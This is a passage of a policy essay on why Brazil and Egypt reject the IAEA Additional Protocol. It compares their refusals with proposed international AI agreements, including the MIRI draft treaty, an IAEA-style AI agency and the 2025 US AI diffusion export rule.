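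Changes of government have made no difference either. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, thought that about half a dozen states with significant nuclear assets opposed the protocol and might not sign without new leaders. Since then, Egyptians have elected a president, the army has removed him, and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi has taken power. Brazil has gone from the left-wing Dilma Rousseff to the far-right Jair Bolsonaro and back to Lula. Both countries still refuse the protocol, which suggests that the refusals depend more on lasting institutions, such as Brazil's navy and the two foreign ministries, than on any one leader's views.

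### What Brazilians told Kassenova

Kassenova concludes that Brazil opposes the Additional Protocol for both normative and practical reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), which published her study, says the main reason is reluctance to accept additional obligations. The practical reasons are still substantial, and each can be addressed without disarmament.

Brazilian experts worried that visits at two to 24 hours' notice could force the navy to reveal where a submarine was. One suggested an exception for the submarine programme. A former IAEA official told Kassenova that short-notice visits might not be essential for the submarine if a protocol covered Brazil's other nuclear work and Brazil and the IAEA agreed special arrangements for the fuel. If the submarine is the main obstacle, such an agreement could largely remove it.

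Some Brazilians also feared industrial espionage. Goldschmidt replied that a centrifuge's casing normally hides its sensitive parts, and that he knew of no case of inspectors leaking centrifuge designs. His answer is more convincing for a finished machine in an enrichment hall than for a workshop where rotors may lie uncovered. The protocol lets a state cover the rotors during inspections, but the state's engineers would have to trust that arrangement at every visit.

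Carlos Feu Alvim, a former secretary of ABACC, feared that applying the protocol would in practice mean abandoning the bilateral system. European experience gives this fear little support, because the European Union's nuclear inspectorate has worked alongside the IAEA under a protocol since April 2004. The fear may still matter in Brazil, where the people who know safeguards best helped to build ABACC.

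Critics inside Brazil told Kassenova that the disarmament argument was convenient because the government could dismiss any further commitment of its own by demanding so much from the nuclear powers.

Brazil's conduct over India supports that criticism. Brazilian officials condemned the American nuclear deal with India as proof of double standards, yet their government backed India's exemption in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kassenova's interviewees most often called this choice "pragmatic". They mentioned solidarity with India, Brazil's partner in other groups of emerging powers. Brazil also hoped for nuclear trade with India. Kassenova concludes that Brazil puts its interests ahead of its principles when the two conflict, as do the countries it criticises.

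Her interviews have limits. Many of the interviewees were anonymous, and serving or retired officials had a policy to defend. The interviews also took place several years before Brazil began negotiating submarine safeguards with the IAEA, so the balance of motives may have changed since.

Grotto argues in *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?* that some progress on disarmament may be necessary to win over certain states, but will not be enough if their security and economic concerns about the new measures remain. This fits the evidence well, though in Brazil's case such progress may not even be necessary. Brazil's resentment is old and probably sincere, but protecting the navy's technology and submarine would probably be enough to keep it out of the protocol even without the resentment. Resentment alone is much less likely to do so, given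 that South Africa, Mexico and Indonesia signed. The bargaining-chip explanation has little support so far, since Brazil has never said what it would accept in return for signing. That judgement will need revising if Brazil offers to sign in exchange for easier terms on submarine fuel.

### Egypt's reasons

Evidence about Egypt's private reasons is thinner, and much of it comes from public statements by officials such as Fahmy. The most direct comparison is Gibbons's (2022) chapter *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, which examines how Japan, Indonesia and Egypt each decided on the protocol. American efforts to promote the protocol succeeded in Japan and Indonesia but failed in Egypt, according to the Arms Control Association's review of her book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*.

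Gibbons argues more broadly that American influence strongly affects which states join nuclear agreements. States close to the United States need only diplomatic persuasion, while more distant ones may need inducements or pressure. Egypt is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this argument, because it receives about US$1.3 billion a year in American military aid and still refuses the protocol. But Washington may never have been willing to risk its relationship with Cairo over the protocol, so Egypt's refusal does not show how it would respond to serious pressure.

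Several of the rival explanations hardly apply to Egypt. It has no centrifuge industry or nuclear submarine to protect. It has kept its legal right to enrich uranium, but it has bought reactors that run on Russian fuel, which would be an indirect way to prepare a weapon.

The wish to avoid questions about past nuclear work may have contributed to Egypt's refusal in 2007, but it is a weak explanation for a refusal that has lasted almost two decades. Egypt announced its decision in December 2007, while the IAEA was still looking into Egypt's unreported experiments. South Korea's admission of its own experiments in 2004 had shown that preparing for the protocol could bring embarrassing work to light. But the IAEA declared Egypt's reporting issues closed in its findings for 2008, and Egypt's position did not soften. South Africa and Libya signed the protocol despite far more serious histories.

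Egypt's complaint about Israel explains more. Egypt has given the same reason for staying out of other arms-control treaties, including some unrelated to nuclear inspections. It also refused the protocol in 2007, when Western suppliers were making acceptance a condition of help with reactors. Egypt probably cares about its position, since it gave something up to hold it, and it had more to lose than Brazil, which found its own way around the suppliers' demands.

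Inequality with Israel is therefore probably the main reason for Egypt's refusal. Egypt also has an obvious security interest in constraining a nuclear-armed neighbour, so its refusal is not purely a matter of principle. Signing would leave it with one less concession to withhold, and might weaken its claim to lead the Arab campaign for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Jordan and the UAE share the grievance but have less of a stake in leading that campaign. The five nuclear powers' failure to disarm seems to matter less to Egypt, and there is little sign that deep cuts to the American and Russian arsenals would persuade it to sign.

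### Evidence that could separate principle from interest

Statistical studies do not yet help much. Karlas writes in *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction* that earlier research on why states ratify treaties on these weapons dealt only with the NPT. He uses survival analysis, which estimates how a state's characteristics affect the time it takes to ratify. He argues that the factors earlier researchers emphasised, security co-operation with the superpowers and involvement in rivalries, do not satisfactorily explain who ratified the NPT or the other treaties. His own model adds the ways joining could help or harm a state's security.

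Rockwood's survey about the protocol, reported in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018), targeted 20 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. All of them already had protocols, so their answers concern implementing one and cannot show why other states refuse.

Somebody could apply Karlas's method to the dates in the IAEA's list but would learn little about Brazil and Egypt, because the results would mostly reflect the behaviour of states with almost nothing to inspect. In 2014 Kassenova counted only six countries with significant nuclear activities that had not signed the protocol: Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Syria, Venezuela and Algeria, which signed in 2018.

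Government papers would be more useful. Brazil's internal review of the protocol in 2004 and the drafts of its 2008 defence strategy should show which ministry objected and on what grounds. If the navy objected to visits first and somebody added the disarmament condition later, interest would be the better explanation. Under Brazil's 2011 access-to-information law, even the most classified papers normally become public after 25 years, though the government can extend this once. The 2004 papers could therefore be open by 2029. For Egypt, the most useful papers would be from late 2007, when ministers had to weigh the protocol against the offers of Western reactor suppliers.

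Both governments could also provide evidence of their motives now, without signing anything. Brazil could tell the IAEA each year how many centrifuge rotors it has made, and Egypt could invite inspectors to undeclared buildings at Inshas. Each could state that it accepted no legal duty and could stop at any time. A government that objected only to new obligations under an unequal treaty would have little reason to refuse this, while one that wanted to protect designs or old experiments would have much more. But even a government with only the first objection could reasonably fear that other states would come to treat a voluntary practice as a duty, so a refusal would be evidence against inequality as the explanation, but not proof.

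## Unequal duties in proposed AI agreements

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from the NPT and the IAEA. If governments adopted one, Brazil and Egypt might again have to decide whether to accept inspections under rules that other states had shaped. As of mid-November 2026, no such treaty existed, and neither country seems to have been asked to sign anything like an Additional Protocol for AI. The literature on these agreements often cites the nuclear system but rarely discusses the states that refused part of it, so much of the comparison is inference.

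### Why the proposals watch chips

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. Developers do not write these numbers by hand. They train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time. The largest models have trillions of weights. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but the result is just a file:

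1 trillion weights × 2 bytes each = 2 terabytes

A file of that size fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it gets the model without paying to train it, and can often retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. This is the main argument for requiring states to make their developers guard weights and for letting inspectors check that they do.

The IAEA's accounting methods would not work for model weights, because copying a model leaves nothing missing. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, after which no government can secure them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may even make AI less safe.

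Most proposals therefore concentrate on chips and training, which are harder to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this point to answer critics who think software is too intangible to inspect. Developing a model requires very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, even if the trained model is intangible.

### The MIRI draft

In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a detailed draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it.

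The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs have no oversight. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the permitted maximum to train.

The draft applies these limits equally to every party, with no equivalent of the NPT's two classes of state. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach many universities and small companies. Declared facilities would be monitored continuously, at first with inspectors on site. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so those countries would probably receive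 most of the inspections.

The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, each with a veto, though the council could add members later. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members. The council decides whether inspectors may visit a suspected secret site at short notice, so the United States and China could each block such a visit to its own territory, but Brazil could not. The inspectorate would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own verification. In return, the council's members would pay for the regular budget.

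A hypothetical Brazilian university shows how the same limits could be felt differently. Suppose that it has 128 H100s and wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 10²³ calculations, a tenth of the maximum. On the draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips perform 10²² calculations in 7.3 days. The university has eight times as many chips and ten times as much to compute:

7.3 days × 10 ÷ 8 = about 9 days

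Before starting this nine-day run, the university would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from one American and one Chinese inspector at the site. An American university would need the same two permissions, but one of them would come from its own government.

The draft lets the inspectorate limit foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centres, and rely more on technical monitoring there. Scher and colleagues admit that this could weaken the agreement if governments thought it unfair. The states with the most military computing would benefit most, much as the United States benefits from the national-security exclusion in its Additional Protocol.

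The draft's first ten articles impose no general duty to guard model weights. However, the inspectorate could demand a copy of any model trained under its supervision, so it would hold files worth stealing. IAEA inspectors take samples of nuclear material, but in amounts too small to make a bomb.

### An IAEA for AI

Other proposals would create a permanent agency and leave more of the rules for later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an agency that would monitor particular companies and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. It contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. An agency that monitors large clusters might seldom visit a country with little advanced AI, such as Egypt, while one that certifies jurisdictions would presumably have to examine Egypt's laws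 and regulators even if there were nothing dangerous to regulate.

The same proposal notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that today's extensive inspections grew from there. It suggests that an AI agency could develop in the same way. This makes the idea more realistic, because governments could start with modest duties. But Brazil and Egypt object to this kind of growth in their nuclear obligations, and a government that knew the history might want to settle at the start how far inspections could go.

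*The Open-Weight Paradox* summarises another version, proposed by Robinson in 2025, in which the United Nations would convene the agency. The United States and China would still begin negotiating first, aiming to set up an initial agency by 2028.

### The American diffusion rule

Governments have come closest to dividing countries into classes for AI through an American export rule rather than a treaty. President Joe Biden's administration issued the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes it as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world market in advanced AI.

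The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Brazil and Egypt were in neither group, so they fell into the large middle tier, where the rule capped how many chips a country could import without special authorisation. Companies could avoid some of the limits by meeting American security and reporting conditions.

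The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights for the most advanced models, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. This restriction applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the maximum in the MIRI draft.

BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the changes. Two days before that period ended in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The European Commission had objected that only some EU members were in the top tier. It is unclear whether Brazil or Egypt complained formally.

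The diffusion rule was closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines than to the Additional Protocol, because it set conditions on sales and did not require any state to accept international inspectors. It was also more unilateral than the guidelines, because Brazil could block changes to those but had no say in the rule, which one government wrote and then dropped within four months.

| Scheme | Who would face most of the checks | Who decides | Position of Brazil and Egypt |
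|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Parties with the most AI chips, chiefly the United States and China | The United States and China, each with a veto | Same training limits as everyone else, but no seat on the council at first |
| Agency that monitors companies and clusters | Frontier developers and large data centres | Not settled | Probably few inspections unless they host large clusters |
| Diffusion rule (2025) | Buyers outside the top tier | The United States | Middle tier, with limits on chip imports |

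### What Brazil and Egypt say about AI

Brazil and Egypt complain about AI in language similar to what they use about nuclear inequality, but their complaints about AI concern who owns the technology and who writes the rules. Neither seems to have objected to unequal AI inspections, which is unsurprising because no one has proposed inspecting either country in particular.

Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, made the most direct historical connection in New Delhi in February 2026, when he revived a phrase of the Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro, who warned in the early 1970s of a "freezing of world power" (Brasil 247's *Mauro Vieira defende soberania digital e governança global da IA*). Vieira applied the phrase to AI, warning that old inequalities between countries could return if a few states or companies controlled the technology. Araújo Castro had used it above all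 against the NPT, which Brazil was then refusing to join, though the newspaper's account of Vieira's remarks does not mention the treaty.

At the same summit a day earlier, President Lula said that neither China's proposed AI organisation for developing countries nor the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, could replace the United Nations. He wanted rules that recognise "the diversity of national trajectories", as reported in O Liberal's *Na Índia, Lula defende governança global da IA liderada pela ONU*. Abdenur had similarly complained in 2004 that the Additional Protocol did not suit every country.

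Brazil has pursued the same aims in other forums. In July 2025, under its presidency, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Egypt, adopted a declaration on AI. Brazil's deputy ambassador to the UN said that September that the declaration put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and called digital sovereignty and the right to development paramount. He added that AI rules should avoid "new forms of structural dependency" (Ministério das Relações Exteriores). *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lula's adviser Celso Amorim wanted developing countries to respond through BRICS and treated data and rare earths as matters of sovereignty.

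Brazil does join voluntary commitments. On 16 November 2026, at the UN climate conference in Turkey, it signed an international pledge on sustainable AI, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* (2026). Dias (2026) argues in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that Brazil won useful agreements with India but little support for its multilateral agenda. Dias quotes a Brazilian campaigner who thought India's industrial policy closely matched what the United States wanted.

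Egypt's position is similar but puts more emphasis on development. Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly warned the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI could open a vast new gap in power between those who had computing capacity, data, skills and money and those who did not. He said technology was a global benefit and not "a closed privilege" of a few states or companies. He supported international rules that included transparency, accountability and human oversight, as well as the transfer of technology to developing countries. According to El Balad, an official of Egypt's communications ministry told an Arab meeting earlier that year that developing countries should help write the rules instead of merely receiving them.

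Many governments now share these concerns. At the 2026 General Assembly, 128 delegations mentioned AI in their speeches, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms that others had shaped.

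Brazil and Egypt would therefore probably judge an AI agreement first by whether they had helped negotiate it. Both support transparency in principle, but that does not commit them to letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The unequal-burden argument would be much weaker against an agreement like MIRI's, because the two leading AI powers would have the most to declare and would have to stop their largest training runs.

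Egypt's complaint about states outside the treaty would also be weaker. Israel has faced few penalties for staying out of the NPT, but states outside the MIRI agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Its parties might also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take stronger action against an outsider that tried to build superintelligence. These measures would satisfy Egypt only if the two powers applied the rules to their friends, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India is a discouraging precedent.

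States would still be unequal in what they could build. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit, and the draft would let people keep using them. A country that had not trained one by then could not catch up. The effect resembles that of the NPT's 1967 cut-off date, and it is close to what Araújo Castro meant by freezing power. It differs in that the leading countries would also have to stop advancing, and anyone could still use the models whose weights developers had published.

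The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and require countries to get the consent of both the United States and China before importing chipmaking machinery. Egypt may have little for inspectors to see, but it would still give up the chance to build a frontier industry. Its government says it wants developing countries to produce technology, not just buy it, so it might consider this a greater sacrifice than admitting inspectors.

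Private companies own most of the important chips and models, whereas Brazil's nuclear industry is a state monopoly. If an American company built a large data centre in Brazil, Brazil would have to admit inspectors to uphold an agreement that mainly concerned the company's models. The company might welcome inspections if they made the site acceptable to American regulators, or object if it feared they would expose its secrets. The government could therefore face pressure from a foreign investor as well as from its own institutions. Brazil's Congress is discussing how to attract investment in data centres, according to Lula's speech in Estado de Minas' *Lula defende governança global inclusiva para IA em cúpula na Índia* (2026), and this would be a reason for Brazil to co-operate.

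### What would make refusal more or less likely

Whether a country refused an AI agreement would probably depend most on what it would lose by refusing. Brazil and Egypt could still buy nuclear goods without accepting the Additional Protocol, but AI chips come from far fewer sources. Nvidia designs the great majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. If the United States and China both enforced an agreement, a country that refused would have almost nowhere else to buy chips. If China stayed out, it could supply countries that refused, as Russia has supplied Egypt's nuclear plant at El Dabaa, and refusal would become much easier.

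Much would also depend on whether inspections were part of the original agreement or came later. Brazil and Egypt accepted the NPT and its basic safeguards and refused only the Additional Protocol. An AI agency that started with modest duties and then asked for more would let its members do the same. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building measures, so a state could accept the early stages and decline a later one.

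The full MIRI agreement would partly remove that option. Its technical body, subject to the council's control, could change the training limits, the cluster size that states must declare and the methods of inspection without other members having to consent again. A government that disliked a change would presumably have to leave the agreement or break it, so a cautious government might refuse to join.

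Vague promises could cause resentment later, as the disarmament pledge in Article VI of the NPT has. The draft gives states precise duties, with deadlines in days, but leaves open when the restrictions would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, and think the halt might have to last for decades. Countries that had joined hoping to build advanced AI eventually could then complain, as Brazil does about disarmament, that they had met their obligations while the promises made to them had no deadline. They would have less reason to complain if the agreement promised them access to measurable amounts of computing power.

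Domestic institutions could matter as much as an agreement's text, given the mixed motives behind the nuclear refusals. Brazil's navy has centrifuges and a submarine to protect, but neither Brazil nor Egypt has a known AI programme as important to its armed forces. Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais in AI by 2028, according to Brasil 247, and is working with Chile on an open language model, LATAM-GPT. If part of this work became a military project with secret designs, Brazil would have a practical reason to resist inspectors as well as a complaint about inequality. Brazil would therefore be easier to bring into an agreement before that happened.
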